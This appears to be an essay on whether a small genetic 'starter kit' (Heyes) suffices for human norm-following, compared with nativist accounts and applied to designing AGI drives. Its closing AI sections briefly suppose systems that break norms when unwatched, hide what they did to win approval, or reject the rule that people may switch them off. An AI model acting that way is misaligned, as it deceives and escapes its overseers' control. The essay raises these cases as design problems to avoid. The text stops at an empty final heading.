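# The minimal genetic starter kit for norm-following, and whether it could serve as a design for AGI drives

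## The claim that a few small genetic changes are enough

Social norms are standards of behaviour that members of a group uphold through approval, disapproval, reward and punishment. As far as ethnographers can tell, every human society has them. Nearly all children pick up the norms of the people around them within a few years. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what a newborn must already have for this to happen. One view is that it needs a mental system that evolved for the purpose. Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at the University of Oxford, has argued that it needs much less, only a genetic "starter kit" of somewhat more interest in other people, a bias of attention towards faces and voices, and larger general capacities to learn and remember. In her view, everything else needed to follow norms comes from culture.

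### The terms of the debate

Norms in this sense cover much more than morality. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) lists rules against theft and promise-breaking, as well as rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk. Such rules need not be written down. In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (2012, a chapter first published in 2006), Sripada and Stich define a norm as any rule that marks actions as required, permissible or forbidden independently of laws and institutions.

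Norms differ a great deal between groups. Sripada and Stich contrast the Semai of the Malaysian rain forest, who forbid even insults and slander, with the Yanomamö of South America, who permit violence to settle conflicts and prize displays of fighting bravado. Joseph Henrich and colleagues studied 15 small-scale societies and found that much of the variation among adults in norms of fairness and cooperation was already present in nine-year-olds. Hence nearly everyone in the debate agrees that children learn which norms to follow, but they disagree about which mechanism does the learning.

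The word "innate" is hard to define because no human trait develops from genes alone or from experience alone. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, a summary of her 2018 book, Heyes (2019) distinguishes three sources of the information that shapes a trait: genetic inheritance (nature), an individual's own dealings with the environment (nurture), and inheritance from other people through social interaction (culture). A trait is innate to the extent that its development depends on genetically inherited information. To judge this, Heyes compares the trait with the child's surroundings. If the surroundings contain too little usable information for a child to learn the trait (a poverty of the stimulus, in the phrase associated with the linguist Noam Chomsky), genes probably supplied what was missing. If they contain enough (a wealth of the stimulus), the child could have learned the trait.

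Mental mechanisms also differ in how specialised they are. A domain-general mechanism handles many kinds of task with the same computations. Associative learning, by which an animal links one event with another or an action with its outcome, is an example. It serves foraging, predator avoidance, mate choice and navigation, and biologists have found it in every animal group they have examined. A domain-specific mechanism handles one kind of task, such as turning print into speech. A specialised mechanism need not be inherited, since people acquire the one for reading by learning.

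Skilled readers have neural and cognitive machinery dedicated to print. Writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too recent for genetic evolution to have produced this machinery. Each reader acquires it through demonstration, instruction, feedback and encouragement from people who can already read. Heyes calls this sort of mechanism a cognitive gadget, meaning a specialised and distinctively human way of thinking that a child builds through social interaction, and that works well because of cultural selection. Cultural selection acts on traits that people pass on socially, so a gadget can spread because its holders teach more pupils, whether or not they raise more children. This account is uncontroversial for literacy, but Heyes contentiously extends it to language, imitation, mindreading (ascribing thoughts and feelings to others) and the way people think about norms.

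Social learning is any learning helped by contact with another agent, even a snail's learning by following a slime trail. Heyes reserves "cultural learning" for social learning through processes specialised for cultural inheritance, for instance because they pass information on more faithfully. Her candidates are selective choice of whom to learn from, imitation, teaching, mindreading and language. Theorists of cultural evolution have mostly assumed that people inherit these abilities genetically. Heyes does not examine teaching at length, but she argues that the others owe their special features to culture. Her claim about the newborn is therefore more demanding than it first looks, because the child has to get started without them.

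### Sripada and Stich's innate norm system

On the nativist account, people genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for learning and applying norms. The standard version is Sripada and Stich's model. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) rejects the nativist account but still rates this model as its clearest statement.

The model has two innate parts. An acquisition mechanism detects cues in other people's behaviour that a norm is in force, infers what the norm requires, and passes the result on. It starts early and runs automatically, and people cannot turn it off, though Sripada and Stich allow that it may wind down at some point after adolescence. An implementation mechanism stores the inferred rule in a "norm database", detects violations, and produces motives to comply with the rule and to punish people who break it. Both motives are intrinsic, meaning that people comply and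 punish as ends in themselves and not only for what they can gain.

Suppose a girl grows up where people take off their shoes at the door. On this model, she would register the pattern, infer the rule and store it. She would then feel some pull to take off her shoes even in an empty house, and some irritation at a guest who kept his on. If she had grown up elsewhere, the same architecture would have stored a different rule. Everyone inherits this architecture and fills its database from local experience, which is how the model explains why norms exist everywhere but vary from place to place.

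Sripada and Stich left important details open. They doubted that punishment could be the only cue that starts the process, because children acquire some rules without ever seeing anyone break them. They also took no position on how the database stores its contents. It might contain sentence-like rules, or a person might compare new cases with remembered examples, such as hitting a defenceless child or keeping a deathbed promise.

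Much of their evidence for intrinsic motives comes from laboratory games. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, 240 people played in groups of four. Each player received 20 monetary units and could keep them or invest them in a group project, which paid every member 0.4 units for each unit invested. If all four invested everything, each ended with 32 units, but a player who kept everything while the other three invested everything ended with 44. In one condition, players could then pay one unit to take three away from another player. The groups changed after each of the six rounds and the players were anonymous, so punishers could not expect to benefit later. Even so, 84.3 percent of the players in this condition punished at least once, and 34.3 percent did so five times or more.

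Adults tell children not to hit babies but seldom tell them to be angry with people who do, and children get angry all the same. Sripada and Stich found it hard to see what except innate machinery could explain these findings, the universality of norms, and the early age at which norms take hold.

Heyes accepts many of these facts but rejects the inference. Literacy is important in many societies, yet nobody inherits a mechanism for it, so we can learn little about genes from the importance of norms. Norms could be universal because societies of people with the same general-purpose minds faced similar problems of cooperation and found roughly similar solutions. Players who punish strangers at a cost to themselves may mistakenly expect to meet them again, or may carry over a habit that has benefited them elsewhere. Children can also learn indignation without instruction, from adults' casual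 remarks and emotional reactions.

These replies are reasonable, and Sripada and Stich did not ask whether children's surroundings contain enough information for them to acquire norms through general learning. But the replies show only that the evidence permits another explanation, without yet supplying one.

### Heyes's starter kit

Heyes describes the genetic starter kit for human cognition as extensive but very similar to a chimpanzee's, so the items she usually lists are only the differences. Her précis groups these differences under emotion and motivation, attention, and cognition.

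| Item | What genetic evolution changed | What the change gives a child |
|---|---|---|
| Social tolerance | Less aggression towards other humans | Access to many teachers and models, not only the mother |
| Social motivation | A stronger tendency to seek and value social rewards | A reason to act and think in whatever way earns those rewards |
| Attention | Inborn preferences for faces and voices | More exposure to people who have something to teach |
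| Associative learning | Associations that form faster, in greater numbers at once, and with closer ties to a particular context | A fuller record of which events and actions lead to which outcomes, and where |
| Executive functions | More inhibitory control, working memory and cognitive flexibility | Better control of impulses, and room to hold and switch between several things in mind |

*Rethinking Norm Psychology* applies a shorter version of the list to norms: greater sensitivity to social rewards, biases to attend to faces and voices, and expanded capacities to learn and remember. It mentions social tolerance only in passing and omits executive functions, unless working memory counts as part of remembering. The evidence for the items ranges from the shape of ancient skulls to the head turns of newborns.

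Heyes calls changes of this kind Small Ordinary. They are small because they are simple differences of degree, and ordinary because they adjust mechanisms that other animals also have. She contrasts them with Big Special mechanisms, which are complex, unique to humans, and specific to one kind of input. Sripada and Stich's acquisition mechanism, if it exists, is Big Special.

Fear of snakes illustrates the distinction. Snakes attract human attention more readily than flowers do, and Heyes accepts that genetic evolution is responsible. But she argues that once a snake has someone's attention, the person learns to link it to something painful through the same computations that would link a flower to something painful. On this reading, evolution changed what reaches the learning mechanism but not the mechanism itself. Heyes compares such adjustments to changes in a computer's scanner and printer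 connections.

Nothing in the kit is specific to norms, since a child who likes social rewards and watches faces will learn more from other people about everything, including food, tools and words. Heyes nevertheless accepts that human adults have Big Special mechanisms. She claims that children build them out of general-purpose parts, with information from the people around them. For norms, she holds that general processes of perception, learning, memory and motivation are enough to bring a young child's conduct into line with what the group approves, without any mental representation of rules. Later, largely through conversation, children come to represent what others expect of them and to reason about what is allowed or required. She calls only this explicit way of thinking a gadget.

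Heyes and the nativists thus disagree partly about evolution. Both accept that socially learned norms mattered a great deal to human ancestors. Nativists think those norms created a selection pressure that led to the genetic evolution of a norm system. Heyes thinks selection among socially inherited ways of thinking produced the system directly. She therefore needs to explain why such a useful skill did not undergo Baldwinisation, the process by which a learned trait comes under genetic control over time.

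Heyes leaves imitation off the list, though many theories of culture treat it as inborn. In the late 1970s psychologists reported that newborn babies copy facial expressions and hand movements, and the finding became widely accepted despite repeated doubts. A large study published in 2016 followed infants over time, tested 11 gestures, and found no evidence that they imitated any of them. Heyes thinks imitation is a product of experience. Adults do not usually imitate robots, for instance, but after brief training in which a robot's movements accompanied matching movements of their own, they imitated robots as much as they imitated people. This shows that experience can extend imitation to new targets, but it does not by itself show that experience created the ability, so the argument depends heavily on the negative findings from newborns.

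The philosopher Kim Sterelny has objected that the explicit side of norm-following may not be a gadget at all. Norms may instead be a distinctive subject that people think about in an ordinary way, much as they think about causes. Heyes, replying to critics in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, allowed that Sterelny may be right. This weakens her position less than it might seem to, because if people reason about norms with the same mental tools they use for other subjects, there is one fewer specialised mechanism to explain, whether by genes or by culture.

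### How much other accounts build in

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts moral nativism, which posits an innate and possibly modular norm psychology, with radical moral empiricism. Most theories are harder to classify. John Mikhail and others, who model moral learning on Chomsky's theory of language, go further than Sripada and Stich and suggest that a few norms may themselves be innate, perhaps those against incest and intentional harm.

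In *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality*, Chudek and Henrich propose that culture supplies the content of norms, but that people inherit nearly everything needed to handle it. This includes dispositions to recognise, remember and adopt norms and to punish violations, as well as shame, guilt and pride as motives and a readiness to learn from prestigious people. Chudek and Henrich argue that once human groups had begun to enforce learned standards, genes that helped people quickly identify local norms and adhere to them would have spread.

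In *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*, Kelly and Davis call their position the Minimal Account. "Minimal" refers to the core on which they see researchers converging, not to a small genetic inheritance. They keep Sripada and Stich's architecture, treating some of its parts as genetic adaptations and others as locally learned. They also keep an intrinsic motive that applies to both one's own conduct and other people's. In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, Westra and Andrews therefore group Kelly and Davis with Sripada and Stich and with Chudek and Henrich.

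The developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello uses the idea of shared intentionality, roughly the capacity to pursue a goal or attend to something jointly with another person. Heyes distinguishes his theory from nativist norm psychology because it rests on a constructivist rather than a computational view of the mind, and she draws on his group's experiments with children. But she treats shared intentionality as another name for mindreading, which she thinks children learn. If children inherit shared intentionality instead, they start with more than her kit contains.

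Shaun Nichols and colleagues assume no innate machinery for norms. They treat people as rational learners who infer rules from evidence. Using experiments and Bayesian models, in which a learner revises the probability of each candidate rule as examples come in, they have shown that general learning could produce subtle features of moral thought, such as the belief that anything not explicitly prohibited is allowed. But the learner in their account already has the concepts of agent, intention and cause, which Heyes describes as rich, genetically inherited resources.

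A theory can claim that children inherit little overall, or that little of what they inherit is specific to norms. Heyes claims both, whereas Nichols thinks children inherit a lot, but nothing specific to norms. Evidence against an innate norm system therefore supports Nichols as much as Heyes, and cannot show on its own that the inheritance is as small as she believes. Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023) agree with many of Heyes's criticisms of rich nativism, but deny that those criticisms require or justify an alternative as lean as hers.

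### The same question for artificial intelligence

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, divides the brain into two parts. More than 90 percent of it by volume, including the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless at first and improve with experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genome specifies, and it steers the learning part with rewards and other signals. Byrnes calls the built-in sources of reward and aversion innate drives. In an AGI that learned in a brain-like way, these would be terms in a reward function written by its designers, who would have to decide which to include. Byrnes expects some to be necessary for general intelligence itself, probably curiosity and perhaps a pull towards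 human speech and activity. The social instincts behind guilt, loyalty and sympathy would be missing unless someone worked out how they operate and persuaded developers to include them. Heyes's kit includes both kinds. Attention to faces and voices resembles something an AGI may need anyway, while designers could leave out social motivation. If a few small additions really are enough to make a norm-follower, designers might need to write only a few social drives. But Heyes's items are additions to what other apes already have, and a machine would lack that inheritance too.

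## What counts as following a norm

Whether a small genetic inheritance is enough to make a norm-follower depends on how much norm-following requires. A toddler who puts her cup where everyone else puts theirs follows a norm in a weak sense. An adult who can explain why the cups go there, and argue that they should go somewhere else, does something much harder, which a theory of the toddler's behavior may not explain.

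### Compliance, enforcement and commentary

Heyes recognises three kinds of normative behaviour. Compliance means tending to do what other members of one's group approve of, and avoiding what they forbid. Enforcement means reacting positively when others do approved things and negatively when they do forbidden ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples of negative reactions range from corrections, disapproving body language and gossip to ostracism and violence. Commentary means saying what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden.

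These behaviours depend on one another. Most people in an office may drink coffee in the morning, but if nobody minds a colleague who drinks tea, the coffee drinkers are merely conforming. Heyes counts behaviour as compliance only to the extent that it fits what the group enforces or says people ought to do.

Sripada and Stich defined norms as rules, and Heyes thinks this gives psychologists an unclear target. The obvious examples of rules are written or spoken sentences, such as "Drive on the right". If a rule in the mind is also a sentence, the definition settles in advance which mental processes produce normative behaviour, which is what psychologists wanted to find out. If it is something else, they need to say what. Some researchers write "standards" instead, but it is unclear whether a standard is a level of quality or just whatever is common, and whether a person must know that others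 share it. Behaviour is a clearer target because researchers can observe it in adults, infants and animals without first deciding what goes on in their minds.

The philosophers Evan Westra and Kristin Andrews doubted that Heyes had got rid of rules, and asked what people comply with or enforce if not a rule. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, Heyes answered that compliance is the part of a person's behaviour that other group members maintain through their reactions, and that enforcement is the part that serves to maintain compliance in others. These definitions refer to each other, but so do those of "buyer" and "seller", and this is harmless. However, the definitions seem too broad. When children hand over their lunch money to a gang of bullies, other members of their group maintain that behaviour by punishment, yet few people would call it a norm. To exclude this case, Heyes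 needs some notion of approval by the wider group, which brings her closer to the standards she wanted to avoid.

Westra and Andrews treat talk of rules as a rough way for theorists to describe patterns of behaviour that a community maintains, rather than as rules in members' heads. Heyes also accepts that norms belong to groups, and she warns against explaining a group's rule against spitting simply by a matching rule in each member's mind. Similarly, members' beliefs about the size of their group do not explain its size. History, ecology and institutions also help to explain both the rule and the group's size.

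### Four grades of norm-following

Heyes's categories don't specify how firmly people hold to a norm or how well they understand it. Four grades help separate these questions. Suppose a woman takes her litter home from the beach.

| Grade | Why she does it | When she would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Everyone else on the beach does | When other people start leaving theirs |
| Rewarded compliance | People smile at those who do and glare at those who do not | When nobody can see her |
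| Unwatched compliance | Leaving it would bother her even on an empty beach | Perhaps only after a long time without any support from others |
| Understanding | She knows that people are required to, and can state, dispute or reject the rule | When she decides that the rule is mistaken |

People can understand a norm without complying with it when unwatched. A thief, for example, understands the rule against theft. Heyes jokes that moral philosophers are no more likely to be good people than literacy experts are to be speed readers. People can also comply unwatched without much understanding, as a Victorian child might have done by standing up by reflex whenever an adult came in.

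Experimenters can tell some of the grades apart by removing the audience. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* describes two experiments modelled on Solomon Asch's, in which a person makes an easy judgement, such as which line is longest, after a majority has given a wrong answer. Haun and Tomasello found that four-year-olds went along with the majority more when they spoke in public than when they pointed in private. In Corriveau and Harris's experiment, children chose the same line as the adults, but relied on what they saw when they needed the longest line to build a bridge for a toy rabbit. Although these children were judging facts rather than duties, the results show that a young child's agreement with a group can depend on who is listening.

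Tipping in a restaurant one will never revisit is a standard example of following a norm for its own sake, because the tipper cannot expect better service next time. But the tipper could still be trying to avoid a cold look from the waiter or any friends present. A traveller who leaves a tip in a hotel room and is gone before the cleaner arrives is better evidence that people follow norms when no one is watching.

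Laboratory games have a similar weakness, because the experimenter can see what players do even if those who pay to punish strangers may be anonymous to one another. Heyes cites experiments in more natural settings, where people in Western populations seldom paid to punish wrongs done to others when no one was watching. These experiments measured enforcement, so people might still comply readily when unwatched.

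A vervet monkey that joins a new group and starts eating what the residents eat is conforming. Heyes would call this compliance only if the monkey changed its diet because the residents rewarded it for eating the local food or punished it for eating something else. The residents would not need to know that their diet was typical of the group, or intend to influence the newcomer.

Heyes gave this example in answer to *Normative expectations in Human and Non-Human Animals*, in which Monsó and Moore presented her with a dilemma. If compliance and enforcement are enough, many simple species may count as normative, but if commentary is necessary, the definition alone rules out every animal without language. They asked about fruit flies, among others. Female flies that watch another female mate go on to prefer males of the same colour as her partner, and the preference can spread into a local tradition.

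Heyes replied that animals can be normative, but only if they show both compliance and enforcement. This excludes the flies unless they also punish unusual choices. Chimpanzees are a doubtful case. They scream when they see aggression against infants, even unrelated ones. But when researchers showed them videos of unfamiliar chimpanzees killing infants, they looked longer than at other aggression, and only one showed any sign of distress or anger. Wasps, mole rats and fairy wrens respond aggressively to members of their species that fail to cooperate, so they may fit Heyes's definition better than chimpanzees do. This would be absurd if following a norm required understanding, but it is acceptable if rewarded compliance is enough.

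A person who refuses to follow a norm she thinks is unjust may still understand it. Suppose that custom reserves the front seats of a bus for one race, and a woman of another race sits there on purpose. Her behaviour looks the same as that of a visitor who has never heard of the custom. Unlike the visitor, she can explain, if asked, what the rule is, what the other passengers expect, and why they are wrong.

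Such a person may even propose a rule her group does not yet have. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) showed in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* that adults and children facing new situations favour rules that would have better consequences if everyone followed them. Someone who had learned only what is common and what earns approval could not make that judgement.

Commentary is the best evidence of understanding, but it can mislead. Adults often invent their reasons afterwards, and young children use normative words before it is clear that they understand them. Three-year-olds who see a puppet handle an object differently from an adult may protest that it "must go in there". Heyes suspects that they have only learned which words change what others do. Schmidt and colleagues regard such protests as real commentary because two- and three-year-olds protest selectively,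 taking into account, for example, whether the players had agreed on the rules of a game and whether an action expressed a norm or only someone's preference. If Schmidt and colleagues are right, some understanding arrives earlier than Heyes thinks, which leaves less time for general learning to produce it.

Monsó and Moore also ask where normative language came from. "I do not like your behaviour" reports a feeling, while "Your behaviour is inappropriate" appeals to something beyond the speaker. Children today can learn the second kind of sentence from adults, but the first people to use it could not. Heyes agrees that her account needs much more detail on how language helps children develop normative thought, but she doubts that it needs a theory of how language evolved. This leaves the origin of words like "ought" unexplained.

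### How people mix the common with the right

People ordinarily separate conformity from understanding less sharply than the table does. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as hours of television watched per day. Some participants estimated the average amount, others gave the ideal amount, and the rest gave the normal amount. People put average viewing at four hours a day but normal viewing at about three. For 14 of the 20 quantities, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal, compared with about seven expected by chance. Both the average and the ideal helped predict what people called normal, but the average had about twice the weight.

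In another of Bear and Knobe's experiments, people learned about a fictional hunting tool called a stagnar. They saw examples of various lengths and read how good each one was for hunting. Their idea of a normal stagnar reflected both the lengths they had seen and how well those lengths worked.

A tool can have a good length without that length being obligatory, and "normal" is a looser word than "required". Another experiment that Heyes cites comes closer to social norms. Children aged 4 to 13 heard that members of a group commonly listened to a certain kind of music. They then disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and explained their disapproval with phrases like "that's not allowed".

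*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a similar link in adults, with a correlation of 0.84 between how common and how appropriate they think a behaviour is, across 150 combinations of a behaviour and a situation. Part of this correlation must arise because people avoid what others disapprove of. The experiment in *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences* tested whether commonness also affects approval, by varying how many different people did something in a written scenario. Participants found behaviour more acceptable when more people did it, but the effect was statistically significant only for morally neutral acts. Commonness may therefore increase approval of harmless habits more than approval of acts that people already think are wrong.

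These findings fit poorly with Sripada and Stich's account, in which the acquisition mechanism responds to approval and punishment, not to mere frequency. Heyes at first described people as conflating two kinds of norm. Joshua Knobe suggested in his commentary that people may instead have a single hybrid representation of how things are and how they ought to be. Heyes is open to this and would expect to find such hybrids in other animals too. On this view, children learn from culture to distinguish how things are from how they ought to be, so that they can think of something as both common and wrong.

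### The felt pressure to comply

Some critics thought Heyes had left out what following a norm feels like. Birch (2023), in *Affect Is at the Heart of Norm Psychology*, imagines talking to a colleague whose contract he knows will soon end. He has decided not to mention it. Telling the colleague would be unpleasant and make the conversation much less predictable. Yet the pressure to be honest and collegial builds until he feels he has to speak. Birch argues that neither learned reward, a liking for predictable surroundings, nor explicit reasoning can explain this pressure, because all three favour silence. He also denies that it is like a practised skill, because people cannot switch off a norm as easily as a tennis player can choose to play badly against her children.

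In *"I Should" Versus "I Want To"*, Theriault (2023) also questioned whether Heyes's account can explain the experience of normativity. Heyes admitted she had neglected such feelings, but she does not want them in the definition of norm psychology because they are hard to study in adults and even harder to study in infants and animals. She suspects that in a case like Birch's she would feel only a general sense of conflict, much as she does when she cannot decide whether to switch supermarket queues.

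Researchers who think people inherit more of what norm-following requires also disagree about the feeling of obligation. Tomasello (2019) describes obligation as pressure that "we" put on "me" to live up to shared expectations. Kelly, in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, thinks there is a strong case for a psychological system dedicated to norms, but not yet a convincing one for a kind of motivation unique to that system.

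Heyes can reasonably leave the feeling out of her definition, but Birch's example does not depend on it. If he gives in and tells his colleague the truth, he complies with a norm even though silence would have been easier and nobody would have known. Heyes's theory has to explain this unwatched compliance, whatever it feels like. A long-rewarded habit of candour might be enough to explain it, although people rarely practise breaking news of this kind.

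### What a designer of safe AI would want

A designer would want an AI system both to follow norms when unwatched and to understand them. A system that merely conformed would copy whatever people around it did, including cheating where cheating was common. A system that complied only for rewards would break norms whenever it could tell that nobody was checking, or could win approval by hiding what it had done. A more capable system would have such opportunities more often.

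Complying even when unwatched would solve that problem, but habits that fit familiar cases may give no guidance in new ones. Suppose an AI assistant could send ten thousand polite job applications in an afternoon. Each might break no existing norm, yet employers could not cope if every applicant's assistant did the same. To see that harm, the assistant would need the kind of reasoning that Levine and colleagues studied. Understanding would also not be enough, because a system can state a rule and still break it, so language models' extensive knowledge of norms does not determine how they will behave.

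A designer who copied only the kit would still have to supply the culture from which, on Heyes's account, children gain understanding.

An agent that understands a rule can also reject it. Designers might welcome this if someone ordered a system to help with an injustice, but not if the system rejected the rule that people may switch it off. They would probably want it to state its objection to a rule of that kind and keep complying, as a civil servant might, rather than act on its own judgement like the woman on the bus.

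## Social motivation: what the child finds rewarding

A child who learns norms from other people's reactions has to care about those reactions. In Heyes's kit, social motivation makes the child care. The term can easily blur three drives that a child could have separately. Tolerance is the ability to stay calm and unaggressive with others nearby. A liking for contingency is pleasure in events that the child's own actions cause, which psychologists call response-contingent stimulation. A liking for approval is pleasure in smiles, warm voices and other signs that someone is pleased with the child, and is close to what Steven Byrnes calls Approval Reward.

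Only a liking for approval gives a child a reason to do what other people want. Tolerating company doesn't, since cows in a herd tolerate one another without seeming to care what the others think of them. Neither does enjoying contingency (seeing one's actions have effects), which a toddler can do alone with a light switch.

Heyes lists tolerance separately from motivation. Her evidence that humans have greater social motivation is that they are born enjoying contingent events, which she says are typically social in origin. But her account of how children learn norms relies on smiles and hugs as rewards, so evidence for one drive has to support a claim about another.

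### Tolerance: skulls, foxes and a gene that shapes the face

Researchers have tried to infer the temperament of past humans from their facial bones. In *Craniofacial Feminization, Social Tolerance, and the Origins of Behavioral Modernity*, Cieri, Churchill and colleagues (2014) measured human skulls from the past 200,000 years and found that brow ridges had shrunk and upper faces had shortened. Testosterone and related hormones promote heavy brows and long faces. Cieri and his colleagues concluded that selection for social tolerance had weakened these hormones' effects on the body.

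The University of Utah's *Did Lower Testosterone Help Civilize Humanity?* (2014) lists a sample of 13 skulls more than 80,000 years old, 41 from between 38,000 and 10,000 years ago, and 1,367 from the twentieth century. Thirteen skulls are a very small sample for a period of more than 100,000 years. Cieri connects the change with the spread of art and advanced tools about 50,000 years ago, but the sample cannot date it that closely because it has no skulls from between 80,000 and 38,000 years ago. No one can tell from bone whether people had less testosterone or fewer receptors for it, though either would fit Heyes's account.

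A bigger difficulty is that changes in temperament may not have caused the changes in faces. McCall (2025), in *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition*, points out that faces continued to become more lightly built after the last ice age, in some respects faster than before. Others have suggested that language and projectile weapons made aggression less advantageous, but these probably appeared too early to explain the later change. McCall instead suggests competition between men for mates, which among recent hunter-gatherers varies mainly with population density. Because density differs from place to place, this explanation gives less reason to expect a single change in temperament across the whole species.

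Comparisons of actual fighting support a difference between humans and other apes more strongly than a recent change in humans. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* cites an estimate that fights between two individuals are 100 to 1,000 times rarer among humans than among chimpanzees or bonobos. Culture must explain some of that gap, since people grow up with rules against fighting. The same article reports a comparison in which about 5 percent of both Neanderthal and *Homo sapiens* fossils had head injuries. The comparison included only 21 injured specimens, and some of the injuries may have been accidental, but it doesn't suggest that *Homo sapiens* was less violent.

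Selective breeding offers more direct evidence that genes can alter tolerance. In 1959 the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. Experimenters put a gloved hand into each cage and recorded how frightened or aggressive the fox was. According to *Human Social Evolution*, they bred from roughly the tamest 10 percent in each generation. Within several generations the foxes approached people willingly, and *Being a Dog* reports that they had much less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood.

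The tame foxes also developed shorter jaws, drooping ears and patchy coats, although nobody had selected for these. Biologists call this set of traits the domestication syndrome, and it is the main reason to think that selecting for a calmer temper could also change the face. Gleeson and Wilson (2023) review a dispute about it in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*. Critics of the experiment observed that its founding foxes came from a fur farm, were few and unusually friendly, and in some cases already had traits of the syndrome. Gleeson and Wilson think the syndrome is real but trace it mainly to changes in reproduction. For example, captive males no longer have to win mates in the usual way, and captive females have different food, predators and stresses. If they are right, a flatter face is poor evidence of a gentler animal.

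This criticism does not cast doubt on the foxes' change in behaviour. But the foxes became tame towards humans, whereas Heyes's account requires humans to have become more tolerant of one another. The tame foxes also sought contact rather than just tolerating it, so breeding for low fear may also increase interest in company. If so, tolerance and social motivation may be harder to separate genetically than conceptually.

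The most detailed genetic evidence in humans concerns the gene BAZ1B. People with Williams syndrome, a rare condition that makes them exceptionally sociable, have only one copy instead of two of about 28 neighbouring genes on chromosome 7, including BAZ1B. Zanella, Vitriolo and colleagues (2019), in *Dosage analysis of the 7q11.23 Williams region*, grew neural crest cells, the embryonic cells that build much of the face. They used four cell lines from people with Williams syndrome, three from people with an extra copy of the region, and four from controls. They then reduced the activity of BAZ1B by about 40 or 70 percent.

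The activity of 448 other genes rose or fell with that of BAZ1B. Many of them, more than expected by chance, have regulatory DNA that differs between nearly all living people and the Neanderthals and Denisovans. Zanella and colleagues called this the first empirical validation of the idea that humans domesticated themselves. But they studied cells in a dish, so their results link BAZ1B to the face without showing whether it affects temperament. They also mention that variants of GTF2I, another gene from the region, underlie unusual sociability in dogs and foxes. This evidence is closer to what Heyes needs, but it comes from other species.

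### Contingency: the pleasure of making things happen

Heyes cites *High-amplitude sucking and newborns* (Floccia, Christophe and Bertoncini, 1997) as evidence for an inborn human liking for contingent events. In the paper's procedure, each strong suck a newborn makes on a dummy plays a speech sound, so a baby who likes producing the sound should suck more.

In the first experiment, newborns who controlled the sounds did not suck significantly more than newborns who heard nothing, although two-month-olds had done so in earlier studies. In the second, sucking increased after the experimenters switched to a new sound, but only if the babies' own sucks were producing it. A third experiment showed that variation in the speech sounds reinforced sucking. Newborns can evidently learn that an action has an effect, but control by itself had no detectable value for them, and variety seems to have been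 what rewarded them. The experiments included no other primates, so they cannot show that the tendency is exaggerated in humans, which would require giving newborn chimpanzees a similar task.

Heyes suggests that increased activity of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, may be responsible. Her reason is that evolution has modified oxytocin in many ways over 700 million years. This makes a further change in humans plausible, but it is not evidence that one happened.

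The evidence that babies enjoy control is better at two months. In the early 1970s the psychologists John Watson and Craig Ramey gave eight-week-olds a pillow that turned a mobile whenever they pressed it with their heads. Over two weeks of ten-minute daily sessions, the babies pressed more and more, and their mothers reported that they smiled and cooed at the mobile. Babies whose mobile moved regardless of what they did showed no such increase in pressing. Watson suggested that babies might come to care about people because people respond to them, rather than caring about the responses because they come from people.

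Babies with little freedom to move also learn this kind of connection. *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect* tested three-month-olds in Tajikistan who spent much of their time in a traditional cradle that restrains the limbs. They kicked more once their kicks moved a mobile.

A mobile is not a person, however, and Ryan Nichols, Moll and Mackey (2019), in *Rethinking Cultural Evolutionary Psychology*, understand Heyes's drive as covering responses from objects as well as people. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Divide a baby's day into short intervals, and define the contingency between an action and an event as:

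P(event given action) − P(event given no action)

The score is 1 if the event always follows the action and never happens otherwise. It is 0 if the action makes no difference.

| What the baby can turn to | Chance of a response after the action | Chance of it otherwise | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mobile tied to the foot | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| A caregiver who smiles at coos | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
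| An adult who frowns at shrieks | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| A visitor who smiles almost all the time | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

A baby with a drive for contingency alone would prefer the mobile to any of the people. It would also enjoy provoking frowns as much as earning smiles, because contingency doesn't depend on whether a response is friendly. That is a serious defect, because norm-followers have to seek approval and avoid disapproval. A baby who liked only smiles would prefer the visitor, who smiles at everything and so teaches it nothing about what people want. To learn from the caregiver, the baby has to find smiles rewarding and also notice that they depend on what it does.

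Later work by Watson and others suggests that babies stop preferring the mobile. In 1985 Lorraine Bahrick and Watson showed infants two screens. One showed live video of the infant's own kicking legs, which is almost perfectly contingent on the infant's movements. The other showed a film of legs the infant did not control, such as another baby's. Five-month-olds looked longer at the film, while three-month-olds as a group had no clear preference. György Gergely and Watson proposed that infants first seek perfect contingency, which helps them discover their own bodies, and at about three months switch to seeking high but imperfect contingency, which is typical of how attentive people respond to them.

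Such a switch would make infants prefer the caregiver to the mobile. But the other baby's legs had a contingency of about zero, so the five-month-olds' choice is better evidence that they had lost interest in perfect contingency than that they liked imperfect contingency. They may have been tired of their own legs. A mobile on a loose string that worked 60 percent of the time would also score about 0.5, and so would the frowning adult. If the switch is inborn and happens on a timetable, children inherit something that is not on Heyes's list.

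### Whether a smile is rewarding from birth

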